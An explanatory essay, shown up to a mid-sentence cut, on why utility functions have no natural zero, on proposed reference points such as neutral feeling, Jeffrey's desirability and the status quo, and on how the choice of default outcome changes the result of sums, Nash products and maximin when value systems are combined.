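# The missing zero of utility, and how a default outcome is used to compare value systems

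## What does a utility function measure, and why does it have no zero?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person might face, representing which outcomes the person prefers and by how much. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe people. Moral philosophers use similar functions to describe moral theories, which also rank outcomes as better or worse. The term "value system" covers both people and moral theories, and refers to anything with a consistent ranking of outcomes and of gambles over outcomes.

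A person's preferences don't determine which outcome should get the number zero, or how large one point of utility should be. This is harmless for someone deciding alone, but it becomes a problem when several value systems have to go into one calculation, as when people divide a gain or when someone must act while unsure which moral theory is true. One common remedy is to choose a default outcome, often a failure such as the collapse of negotiations or everyone's death, and give it the value zero for every party. How much this can achieve depends on what the numbers measure.

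### Building utility from lotteries

Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, trace attempts to measure utility back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and describe a later effort to build economics on rankings alone. Any numbers in the right order can represent a ranking, so a ranking gives too little information to someone who has to choose under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example with two even gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. But if only the order matters, the top outcome can be numbered 10 instead of 5, and the second gamble then has the higher average, 5, even though the ranking of the outcomes is the same.

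The solution is to include preferences among gambles in the evidence. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed this in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed it into a full theory in 1944. The basic object in their theory is the lottery, which assigns a stated probability to each of several outcomes.

Suppose a traveller, Ann, likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. To measure how much she likes Bangkok, we pick two of the cities as endpoints and give them any two numbers in the right order, say 0 for Amsterdam and 100 for Cardiff. We then offer Ann a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives her Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the lottery if *p* is close to 1 and Bangkok if *p* is close to 0. Somewhere in between, she is indifferent. If that happens at *p* = 0.75,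 Bangkok gets the same number as the lottery, 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75. If she were indifferent at *p* = 0.05, Bangkok would get 5, which would mean she likes it only slightly better than Amsterdam, relative to how much she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.

A utility scale can extend past its endpoints, so they need not be the best and worst possible outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain how in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Suppose Ann likes Dublin even more than Cardiff, and ranks Cardiff level with a lottery that gives a 4/5 chance of Dublin and a 1/5 chance of Amsterdam. Then 100 = 4/5 × *u*(Dublin), so Dublin gets 125. Suppose she also likes staying at home less than Amsterdam, and ranks Amsterdam level with a 1/5 chance of Cardiff and a 4/5 chance of staying at home. Then 0 = 20 + 4/5 × *u*(home), so home gets −25. The minus sign means that Ann likes staying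 at home less than Amsterdam, but not that staying at home is bad for her, because setting Amsterdam at zero was a choice.

This procedure yields usable numbers only if Ann's preferences are consistent, which modern versions of the theory define by four conditions, or axioms. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, Ann likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity means that if she likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third. Continuity means that if she ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to her as the one in the middle. Independence means that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of the same third lottery into both. The theory also assumes that Ann treats a lottery whose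 prizes are further lotteries as the simple lottery that results from multiplying the probabilities through.

Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, proves that such conditions suffice, and Ann's numbers illustrate the proof. Suppose she faces an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Independence allows her to swap Bangkok for the lottery she ranks level with it, which gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. She then has a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Every lottery over the three cities can be reduced in this way to a chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, and Ann prefers the larger chance of Cardiff. On the scale from 0 to 100, the chance here is 37.5, the average of 75 and 0. The axioms therefore imply, without a separate assumption, that she ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

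All of this depends on accepting the axioms, which people dispute. Many say that no chance of gaining $10 could justify any risk of death, which would violate continuity, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The better-known objection is to independence. In a problem the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, one option pays $2,400 for certain, while the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets out of 100, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. If the 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34*u*($2,400) to exceed 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0), and the second requires the reverse. Bonanno concludes that expected utility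 theory better describes how rational people should choose than how people do choose. Someone who keeps both of Allais's preferences has no utility function of this kind, so the question of where its zero lies does not arise.

For people who do satisfy the axioms, a utility of 75 means that they are indifferent between the outcome and a gamble with a 75% chance of the upper endpoint and a 25% chance of the lower one. Bonanno stresses that a person can know her own ranking perfectly well and have no answer to the question "what is your utility function?" The numbers also reflect her attitude to risk. If Ann would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, then on a scale from 0 for nothing to 100 for $100, the $40 gets more than 50, whether because the next $60 would do little for her or because she dislikes gambling. It is a separate question whether utility in this sense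 tracks how well a person's life goes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that the standard objection to a famous argument for utilitarianism by the economist John Harsanyi is that nothing has yet connected its utility numbers to well-being.

### The uniqueness theorem

The numbers 0 and 100 for Amsterdam and Cardiff were arbitrary. With 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would have got 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a function *u* represents someone's preferences over lotteries, so does *au* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, and no other function does. The offset *b* sets where zero falls, and the factor *a* sets the size of one unit of utility.

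The proof that the offset makes no difference takes two lines. Let EU(*L*) be the expected utility of a lottery *L* that gives outcomes 1 to *m* the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, and let *M* be any other lottery. Since the probabilities in each lottery add up to 1:

Expected value of *au* + *b* under *L* = *a*(*p*₁*u*₁ + … + *p*ₘ*u*ₘ) + *b*(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ) = *a*·EU(*L*) + *b*

Difference between *L* and *M* = [*a*·EU(*L*) + *b*] − [*a*·EU(*M*) + *b*] = *a*·[EU(*L*) − EU(*M*)]

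The offset cancels, and a positive *a* cannot change the sign of what is left. Whichever lottery came out ahead under *u* still does.

The construction also shows that only *a* and *b* can be chosen freely. Suppose two functions both represent Ann's preferences. If we rescale each so that Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, both must give Bangkok 3/4, the expected utility of the lottery Ann considers equally good. The same reasoning fixes the value of every other outcome, so the rescaled functions are identical, and the originals could differ only in offset and unit.

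Comparing three equally accurate versions of Ann's utility function shows which statements describe Ann and which describe only the choice of scale.

| | Amsterdam 0, Cardiff 100 | Amsterdam 1, Cardiff 5 | Bangkok 0, Cardiff 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Bangkok | 75 | 4 | 0 |
| Cardiff | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Step from Amsterdam to Bangkok ÷ step from Bangkok to Cardiff | 3 | 3 | 3 |
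| Cardiff ÷ Bangkok | 1.33 | 1.25 | undefined |
| Sign of Amsterdam | zero | positive | negative |

Rescaling doesn't change the order of the cities or the ratio between two differences in utility. On every scale, Ann gains three times as much by going from Amsterdam to Bangkok as by going from Bangkok to Cardiff. Rescaling can change the ratio between two utilities, so "twice as good" has no meaning for outcomes on such a scale. "Amsterdam has negative utility" has no meaning either, because a different offset would make the number positive without changing any of Ann's choices.

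### The comparison with temperature

Scales of this type are usually called interval scales, a name the psychologist S. S. Stevens gave them in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). He sorted scales by which changes to the numbers leave them just as useful. On an interval scale, one can multiply by a positive constant and add a constant, and the zero is "a matter of convention or convenience". On a ratio scale, such as length or weight, one can only multiply, as in converting inches to feet, because zero already means none of the quantity. Calendar dates form an interval scale, so it makes no sense to call one year twice another, but periods of time form a ratio scale, and one period can be twice as long as another. The utilities of outcomes are like dates, while the gain in utility from one outcome to another is like a period, with a natural zero when the two utilities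 are equal.

Everyday temperature is the standard example of an interval scale. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, a rescaling of the form *au* + *b*. Ratios between temperatures change under this conversion, so 20 °C is twice 10 °C in number, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 °F and 50 °F. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves compared utility to temperature, including the history of its measurement. At first people could judge only that one body was warmer than another, and any numbers in the right order would have recorded that. Gas thermometers then fixed the scale except for its offset and unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did the same for utility, using preferences among lotteries instead of thermometer readings.

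In 1854 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. This gave temperature ratios a physical meaning and the scale an absolute zero, at −273.15 °C. Measured from absolute zero, the day at 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than the day at 10 °C.

The comparison with temperature stops here, because Thomson's zero came from facts about heat engines, which judgements that one thing is warmer than another don't include. Preferences among lotteries are all comparisons of this kind, and they stay the same when the offset changes, so asking Ann more questions about lotteries could never reveal a zero. It would have to come from something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, one would need to argue, for instance, that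 a rational preference ordering should include a privileged option with zero utility; ratios of distances from that option would then have meaning. Proposed candidates include the absence of pleasure and pain and the status quo, and each needs its own defence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not try to fix a zero, but they warned, using heat as their example, against declaring that a quantity could never turn out to have more numerical structure than it now seems to have.

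Temperature would have another advantage over utility even without Kelvin's discovery. The same thermometer can be used on different bodies, whereas questions about lotteries measure only the person who answers them.

### The missing zero and the missing unit

Suppose Bob ranks the three cities as Ann does and, like her, is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. The same numbers, 0, 75 and 100, then describe both of them, and they would make identical choices. But the trip may matter more to one than to the other. Cardiff may be a dream come true for one and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it in a similar case, only "the best of a bad lot" for the other.

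Two kinds of claim about Ann and Bob are easy to confuse. A unit comparison is about gains and losses, such as the claim that Ann gains more than Bob from going to Cardiff instead of Bangkok. A level comparison is about how well off each of them is, such as the claim that Ann in Cardiff is better off than Bob in Cardiff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes the two by which rescalings of utility leave each comparison unchanged.

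If Ann and Bob each have their own unit and offset, neither unit comparisons nor level comparisons between them have any meaning. Multiplying Bob's numbers by 10 raises his gain from Bangkok to Cardiff from 25 to 250 while Ann's stays at 25, yet both functions still describe their owners equally well. If some further argument ties the two units together, so that multiplying Bob's numbers requires multiplying Ann's by the same factor, then unit comparisons make sense. Level comparisons still do not, because the offsets remain separate. Adding 500 to all of Bob's numbers leaves his gain at 25 but raises his level in Cardiff from 100 to 600, far above Ann's. Level comparisons become meaningful once the offset is common as well.

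Giving two people's utilities a common unit and a common offset still does not establish a zero. Subtracting 1,000 from every number for both people preserves all the comparisons between them, even though it makes every utility negative. Saying that Bob's utility is above or below zero requires a scale that cannot be shifted at all.

Fixing a zero does not fix a unit. If Amsterdam is fixed at zero for both Ann and Bob, Bob's gain from Bangkok to Cardiff can still be 25 or 250, because multiplying his utilities by 10 leaves zero unchanged. The shared zero therefore doesn't help us tell whether Ann or Bob gains more. Whether a decision for the two of them needs the zero, the unit or both depends on the rule that combines their utilities.

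Moral theories raise the same difficulty. Their counterpart of utility is choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes the traditional view that choiceworthiness has no privileged zero dividing good from bad, and that ratios of differences are fixed while the offset and the unit are not. Someone unsure which of two theories is true therefore cannot simply multiply each theory's figure for an option by the probability that the theory is true and add the results. If one theory values only happiness and the other only virtue, neither contains a rate of exchange between the two, and averaging their figures would be like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. The paper surveys several proposals for putting theories on a common scale and finds reason for optimism in them, though it grants that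 all of them face objections, some significant.

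## Do pleasure, goodness or the status quo supply a natural zero?

Questions about lotteries cannot reveal a zero, so anyone who thinks that a value system has one must find it elsewhere. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have looked for it in feelings that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, in news that changes nothing, in the meaning of "good" and in a person's present position. Such a zero works as a common reference only if it stays the same when people's beliefs and circumstances change. It would be much more useful if two people who shared it could compare the sizes of their gains.

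### Neutral feeling

Bentham held that a pleasure has an intensity and a duration, and that pains count against pleasures on the same scale. The economist Francis Edgeworth later formalized this with calculus, defining the value of an episode as its intensity added up over every moment it lasts. Zero is then the intensity at which pleasure gives way to pain. This describes a zero, but it doesn't show that a numerical scale must put its zero there. In *Measuring the hedonimeter*, Skyrms and Narens (2019) argue that it must, using time where von Neumann and Morgenstern used chance. They credit the idea to a 1997 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues.

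Suppose Ann compares episodes that all last an hour. An hour with forty minutes at one intensity and twenty at another resembles a lottery with chances of 2/3 and 1/3, so her preferences among such episodes, like preferences among lotteries, don't determine the offset or the unit. Once the episodes differ in length, the offset matters. An hour at intensity 5 is worth 5, and two hours at intensity 2 are worth 4, so the hour is better. If we add 10 to every intensity, the hour is worth 15 and the two hours 24, and the order reverses. Only one position for zero fits all of Ann's preferences. She can find it by asking at what intensity an extra minute would make an episode neither better nor worse. Varying the duration therefore fixes the zero of pleasure, as heat engines fixed the zero of temperature, and gives a ratio scale, on which one evening can be twice as pleasant as another.

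The argument assumes that the order of moments within an episode makes no difference. Someone might object that dessert is better after the main course, but Skyrms and Narens reply that serving it first changes how intense the pleasures are, which the calculation already includes. They admit that other assumptions are psychologically questionable, including that people can rank every pair of episodes. Simmons, in *The Quantification of 'Happiness'*, rejects the project from the start, arguing that pleasure and pain do not belong on one metrical scale.

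If the assumptions hold, the zero is stable, because it is defined without reference to Ann's beliefs or options. But it is a zero for feelings, while Ann's lottery utilities measure her preferences, and she may prefer an unpleasant evening with a sick friend to a neutral one alone. To use neutral feeling as the zero of her utility function, we would have to assume that only feelings matter to her. We also couldn't use this zero for a moral theory that values only virtue.

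The unit stays arbitrary for each person, and Skyrms and Narens hold that it corresponds to nothing in reality. They contrast Derek Parfit's argument about huge populations whose lives are barely worth living, which needs a real zero, with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which needs a real unit. The monster is a creature that gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that utilitarians would have to give it everything. A hedonic scale of this kind gives meaning to "barely worth living" but not to "so much more than anyone else".

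Classical utilitarians add up people's pleasures, which requires a common unit. Skyrms and Narens propose multiplying them instead. In their example, Peter gets 5 from option A and 4 from option B, while Paul gets 2 and 3. The sums are equal, but if we multiply Peter's numbers by 100, the sum is 502 for A and 403 for B. The product is higher for B both before the change (12 to 10) and after it (1,200 to 1,000). This rule needs each person's zero but not a common unit. It doesn't supply a common unit either, so we still can't say which of two distributions is more equal. If one distribution gives Adam 1 and Eve 20, and another gives each of them 5, the second looks more equal. If we multiply Adam's numbers by 20, the first becomes 20 and 20, the second becomes 100 and 5, and the first looks more equal. The second has the higher product in both cases.

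The lack of a unit is a bigger problem when one person is happy and another suffers. Suppose Eve has a pleasure of 2 and Adam a pain of 1 in the first scenario, and Eve has a pleasure of 1 and Adam feels neither in the second. We know who is on which side of zero, but not whether Eve's extra pleasure outweighs Adam's pain. Skyrms and Narens try dividing the group's pleasure by one plus its pain, which makes the scenarios equal. But the second scenario scores higher if Adam's numbers are multiplied by 10, and the first scores higher if they are divided by 10. Skyrms and Narens find no sensible way to combine pleasure and pain, and restrict the product rule to cases where everyone is above zero.

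Risk causes trouble even there. Suppose Adam gets 1, 3 and 5 from options A, B and C, and Eve gets 5, 3 and 1. The products are 5, 9 and 5. An even gamble between A and C gives each of them 3 on average. If a planner multiplies these averages, the gamble scores 9, although both of its possible results score 5. This violates independence. If the planner multiplies first and then averages, the gamble scores 5 and B scores 9, although Adam and Eve are both indifferent between the two. Bykvist and Gustafsson (2023), in *The Pursuit of Happiness*, a review of the book in which Narens and Skyrms developed their theory, show a more serious problem with the second method. One option gives Alice and Bob 6 each. The other gives them an even chance of 9 each or 1 each, which is 5 each on average. The average product is 41 for the gamble and 36 for the certain option, so the gamble ranks higher even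 though both people expect it to be worse for them. As Skyrms and Narens acknowledge, a theorem of Harsanyi's implies that a planner who wants to avoid both kinds of problem must add utilities instead, and so needs a common unit.

Bykvist and Gustafsson allow some comparisons of gains between people. Suppose Ann likes Marmite and is neutral about margarine, while Bob hates Marmite and likes margarine exactly as much as Ann likes Marmite. Ann's preference for Marmite over margarine spans the distance from neutral to liking. Bob's opposite preference spans that distance plus the distance from hatred to neutral, so it must be stronger. Besides a shared zero, the example assumes that one of Ann's likings equals one of Bob's in strength. On scales with a shared zero, one such match fixes the relative unit completely. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, suggest that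 similarities in people's anatomy and evolutionary history could make such matches a matter of fact, in which case the unit would come from biology and not from the neutral point.

### News that changes nothing

In *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey assigned utilities, which he called desirabilities, to propositions. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that a proposition's desirability is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is. Jeffrey gave zero to any proposition that is bound to be true, such as "it will rain or it will not", because learning it would be no news, and so neither good news nor bad.

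It follows that zero always lies between a proposition and its negation. Let *p* be the probability that *A* is true. "*A* or not *A*" is certain, so

*p* × Des(*A*) + (1 − *p*) × Des(not *A*) = 0

and unless both desirabilities are zero, one must be positive and the other negative. Good news lies above zero and bad news below it, as one would want.

But the probabilities in this average are the person's own, and they change. Suppose Ann's employer is about to send her to Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff, which she values at 0, 75 and 100 on her old scale. At first she thinks Amsterdam is most likely, but then she hears a rumour that it will be Cardiff. We find Jeffrey's numbers by subtracting the average from each of the old ones.

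| | Before the rumour | After the rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff | 60%, 20%, 20% | 10%, 20%, 70% |
| Average on the old scale | 35 | 85 |
| Amsterdam | −35 | −85 |
| Bangkok | +40 | −10 |
| Cardiff | +65 | +15 |

Bangkok has gone from good news to bad news, although Ann likes the three cities as much as before. If her employer then confirms Bangkok, the average becomes 75 and Bangkok gets zero.

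We could instead keep the values of the cities fixed and let the value of the certain proposition differ from zero. Schwarz shows that we cannot keep both fixed, and thinks we are mistaken to ask which choice is correct. Some examples favour moving the zero. If two prizes are worth $5 each to Ann and she already has one, she should pay $5 for the other, not $10. But if desirability measures how happy she would be to learn that she had both, $10 seems right. Schwarz compares the dispute to arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and takes it to support the view that zero is a convention.

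Jeffrey's zero is therefore a poor common reference for two people. If Ann has not heard the rumour and Bob has, Bangkok is good news for her and bad news for him, even if they rank all lotteries over the three cities alike. If they had the same beliefs, their zeros would align but their units would not. Even for one person, Jeffrey's framework can determine the scale less precisely than preferences over lotteries do. *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* distinguishes the case where preferences fix desirabilities up to a choice of offset and unit from the case where they also permit rescalings of the form (*au* + *b*)/(*cu* + *d*), which can change the ratio between two of Ann's own gains.

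### Defining "good" by "better"

For Jeffrey, a proposition is good news if it is better than its negation. Several philosophers have used much the same comparison to define "good" itself, which would give a zero from a ranking alone. Brogan gave an early version in *The Fundamental Value Universal*, where "A is good" means that A's existence is better than its non-existence. Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa later worked out a fuller set of definitions, which Zimmerman (1983) sets out in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*. They begin with "intrinsically better", meaning better in itself, apart from any effects. A state of affairs is indifferent if it has the same value as its negation. It is neutral if it has the same value as something indifferent, good if it is better than something indifferent, and bad if something indifferent is better than it.

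These definitions produce a zero only if something is indifferent. Zimmerman accepts that something is, but objects that the definitions then make every state of affairs good, bad or neutral. Suppose the value of a pleasure is its intensity times its duration. A pleasure of intensity 10 is then worth 50 if Smith feels it for 5 units of time and 200 if he feels it for 20. The fact that Smith feels a pleasure of intensity 10, with no duration specified, has no definite value. Zimmerman would say the same of "Smith is pleased", since Smith may be pleased at someone else's pain. He repairs the definitions by giving value only to states of affairs that are better or worse than something, so some have no place on the scale, not even at zero.

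Another objection is that a definition should not decide which theories of value are possible. Chisholm and Sosa's definitions make it self-contradictory to hold that some things are good but nothing has exactly the same value as its own negation. Gustafsson argues against defining either word by the other in *Neither ‘Good’ in Terms of ‘Better’ nor ‘Better’ in Terms of ‘Good’* (2014). Erik Carlson offers new definitions in *‘Good’ in Terms of ‘Better’* (2014) and says they exclude no reasonable theory of value, but Gustafsson rejects these too in *Still Not ‘Good’ in Terms of ‘Better’* (2016). Gustafsson also defends a category of "undistinguished" value, besides good, bad and neutral, in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value* (2020). If there is such a category, something can be neither good nor bad without being at zero.

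Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, agrees with Brogan that all facts about goodness are facts about what is better than what, but he doesn't tie "good" to a single comparison. Calling something good usually means that it is better than some obvious standard, which changes with the context. For example, "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse. He says that goodness, unlike width, has no absolute zero. An electron has zero width, and that is a further fact beyond the fact that nothing is narrower.

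On this account, an outcome's goodness is its distance from whatever we compare it with. Such distances have a natural zero on any interval scale. Calling the distance "goodness" adds nothing to the ranking, and someone still has to choose what to compare the outcome with.

Broome's argument also limits the use of neutral feeling as a zero for goodness. He grants that a person's wellbeing has a natural zero, where a life contains none of the things that make lives better or worse. But we can still sensibly ask whether it is better that such a life be lived than not, so zero wellbeing is not zero goodness by definition. That question belongs to the debate about death and the neutral level of a life.

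A shared standard of goodness doesn't fix the unit any more than a shared neutral feeling does. A moral theory that values only happiness and one that values only keeping promises may both count it as good that someone keeps a promise to visit a lonely friend, but their agreement doesn't show which theory has more at stake.

### The status quo

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people actually choose, puts the zero at a reference point, usually what a person has now. In this theory, people value changes from that point rather than final outcomes. A loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, so the curve that relates money to value has a kink at the reference point. Someone who chose this way would reveal a zero, because an experimenter could look for the kink.

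But the zero is easy to move. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine that they had just received 1,000 and could now have either another 500 for certain or an even chance of another 1,000. Most took the 500. Another group imagined having received 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and most gambled. Both groups were choosing between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. The description moved the reference point from 1,000 to 2,000, and the majority choice changed. Negotiators who use the status quo as their zero must also agree on what it is.

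According to Luce (2010), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*, Nozick once proposed to compare people's utilities by equating the kinks in their curves. One kink each would line up two people's zeros and leave their units free. Luce's own theory goes further than any other proposal here, because it yields a unit as well as a zero. He adds to gambles a second kind of evidence, preferences about things people receive together, such as a steak and a can of soup, or a cheque and a bill in the same post. Under his assumptions, utility obeys the rule

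*U*(*x* and *y* together) = *U*(*x*) + *U*(*y*) + δ × *U*(*x*) × *U*(*y*)

where δ is −1, 0 or 1, depending on the person. Receiving nothing must have utility zero, because adding nothing to *x* must leave *U*(*x*) unchanged for every *x*.

Suppose two gifts worth a and b separately are worth a + b + δab together. If each is worth 0.5, the pair is worth 0.75 to someone with δ = −1, 1 to someone with δ = 0, and 1.25 to someone with δ = 1. If we double every utility, the rule still holds for the person with δ = 0, who therefore has a ratio scale with a free unit. For the person with δ = −1, the gifts would now be worth 1 each and 1.5 together, but the rule gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. When δ is −1 or 1, no factor except 1 preserves the rule. Luce calls this an absolute scale, since neither the offset nor the unit is free. The scale is also bounded on one side, since gains never reach 1 for people with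 δ = −1 and losses never reach −1 for people with δ = 1.

He then proposes that an outcome for one person matches an outcome for another when the two outcomes have equal absolute utility. Suppose Ann and Bob both have δ = −1 and value two sums of money received together the same as their total. Each then values *x* dollars at 1 − e^(−α*x*), where α is a constant that depends on the person's attitude to gambles. If α is 0.002 for Ann and 0.001 for Bob, $100 for Ann matches $200 for Bob, at a utility of about 0.18. Luce expects α to be lower for wealthier people, who would need more money for the same satisfaction.

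The assumptions are strong. The order and grouping in which things arrive must make no difference, and everything must have an opposite that exactly cancels it. A gamble between $100 and $40 must be as good as $40 together with a gamble between $60 and nothing, an equivalence Luce considers highly rational. The utility of a gamble between a gain and nothing must equal the utility of the gain multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of winning it.

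The number of people the theory covers is also unknown. A person's type can be found by offering a choice between two even gambles with the same average, one on $160 or $50 and the other on $140 or $70. People who prefer the wider spread have δ = 1, those who prefer the narrower have δ = −1, and those who are indifferent have δ = 0. Luce says his own type for money is δ = −1. Informal polls at three of his talks suggested that most academics share it, with a few at 1 and hardly any at 0, but he states that the sizes of the classes are unknown and that serious data are needed. He also suspects that a person's type may differ between activities such as finance and mountain climbing.

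The utilities measure changes from what Ann has, so her zero moves whenever her circumstances change. If she grows richer and her α falls, the amount that matches Bob's $200 also changes. When two people differ in type, gifts that match separately need not match when combined. Two gifts may each be worth 0.5 to both people, yet together be worth 1.25 to one and 0.75 to the other.

Luce's theory also separates the zero from the unit unusually clearly. Two people with δ = 0 both put receiving nothing at zero, but he sees no way to compare their gains. For everyone else, the unit comes from the limit on their gains or losses, which his scale sets at the same size for each person. If Ann and Bob both have δ = −1, the most Ann could ever gain therefore equals the most Bob could. Their choices between gambles or bundles could not show that these two limits are the same amount of satisfaction, and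 Luce offers the matching only as a hypothesis about what a comparison between people might mean.

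## When does the choice of zero change what is chosen?

Suppose we must choose one of three agreements, X, Y or Z, to compromise between two value systems, A and B, and cannot use a lottery. Assume for now that we have a unit for each system's utility. With A's utility listed first, the agreements give X = (10, 2), Y = (7, 5) and Z = (3, 10). The default could be total failure, which gives (0, 0), or the status quo, which gives (6, 0) because it is fairly good by A's standards but no better than total failure by B's.

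We could combine the two value systems by adding their gains over the default or by multiplying those gains. Multiplying gives the Nash product, which John Nash proposed in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems.

| | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains over total failure | 10, 2 | 7, 5 | 3, 10 | |
| Sum | 12 | 12 | 13 | Z |
| Product | 20 | 35 | 30 | Y |
| Gains over the status quo | 4, 2 | 1, 5 | −3, 10 | |
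| Sum | 6 | 6 | 7 | Z |
| Product | 8 | 5 | excluded | X |

Z has the largest total gain under either default. Measuring from the status quo instead of total failure lowers A's gain by 6 for all three agreements, so the order of the totals stays the same. The product of the gains is largest for Y when we measure from total failure, but for X when we measure from the status quo.

Z has no product in the last row because it would leave A worse off than the default. As d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, Nash's rule does not rank outcomes that leave anyone no better off than the default. If the formula were applied to such outcomes, an agreement that left A worse off by 3 and B by 10 would score 30, the same as one that left them better off by those amounts.

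The option with the larger product changes from Y to X because the product depends on the proportion by which each gain changes. Going from Y to X multiplies B's gain by 0.4 from either zero. It multiplies A's gain by about 1.4 when measured from total failure, so the product falls, but by 4 when measured from the status quo, so the product rises. A is 3 points better off either way, but those points raise A's gain from 7 to 10 in the first case and from 1 to 4 in the second.

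We can get any of the three agreements by moving A's default alone. If B's default stays at 0 and A's is *d*, the products for X, Y and Z are 2(10 − *d*), 5(7 − *d*) and 10(3 − *d*). Z wins if *d* is below −1, Y if it is between −1 and 5, and X if it is between 5 and 10.

Adding a constant to all of a party's utilities doesn't change its gains over the default outcome, but choosing a different default outcome can. If we add 100 to all of A's utilities, the status quo goes from 6 to 106 and X from 10 to 110, so A's gain from X is still 4. The Nash product therefore depends on which default outcome the parties name, but not on the offset either of them uses.

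A default can also affect the choice by giving someone a veto. If A can insist on the status quo, Z is unavailable because A ranks it below the status quo, and the sum leaves X and Y tied. The veto depends only on A's ranking, so it requires no zero.

### Why offsets cancel in a sum

Let *w*ᵢ be the weight on party *i*, and suppose we add an offset *b*ᵢ to that party's utilities. For any two options *x* and *y*:

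Σ *w*ᵢ[*u*ᵢ(*x*) + *b*ᵢ] − Σ *w*ᵢ[*u*ᵢ(*y*) + *b*ᵢ] = Σ *w*ᵢ[*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*y*)]

The offsets cancel even if each party has a different one, just as they do when one person compares lotteries. The same holds if the weights are probabilities. Someone who is unsure which of two moral theories is true and maximises expected choiceworthiness doesn't need to know where either theory's zero lies.

Harsanyi's theorem about utilitarianism has this form. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, states a version in which society and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Society's utility must then equal

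*v*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *b*

A change in any member's offset only changes the constant *b*, which is the same for every *x* and so cannot affect the ranking.

Changing the units of one person's utilities, unlike changing the zero, can change which outcome has the highest sum. If we double all of A's utilities, the sums become 22 for X, 19 for Y and 16 for Z, and X replaces Z as the choice. People who add utilities therefore don't need to agree on which outcome gets the value zero, unless they also use that outcome to set the units.

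### When offsets do not cancel

The proof works because the formula is linear, the weights don't depend on the offsets, we compare totals by subtracting them, and the same parties appear in both totals. If any of these conditions fails, the choice of zero can change which option is chosen.

A product is not linear. If we add *b* to A's utilities, then

(*u*_A + *b*) × *u*_B = *u*_A × *u*_B + *b* × *u*_B

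and the last term differs from one agreement to another. Moving A's zero from total failure to the status quo means setting *b* = −6, which takes 12 off the product for X, 30 off Y and 60 off Z. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off party does best, isn't linear either. Measured from total failure, the lower figures are 2, 5 and 3, so maximin picks Y. Measured from the status quo they are 2, 1 and −3, and it picks X. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls a rule "zero independent" if such shifts make no difference to it, and finds that the sum passes this test while maximin and the Nash product fail. The two rules fail to different degrees, however. If we add 10 to both parties' utilities, maximin still picks Y, but the products become 240, 255 and 260, and the Nash product now picks Z.

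Even a sum depends on the zero if we use the zero to set the unit. Suppose we give each party's default the value 0 and its best agreement the value 1. With a default of *d* and a best utility of *m*, the rescaled utility is

(*u* − *d*) / (*m* − *d*)

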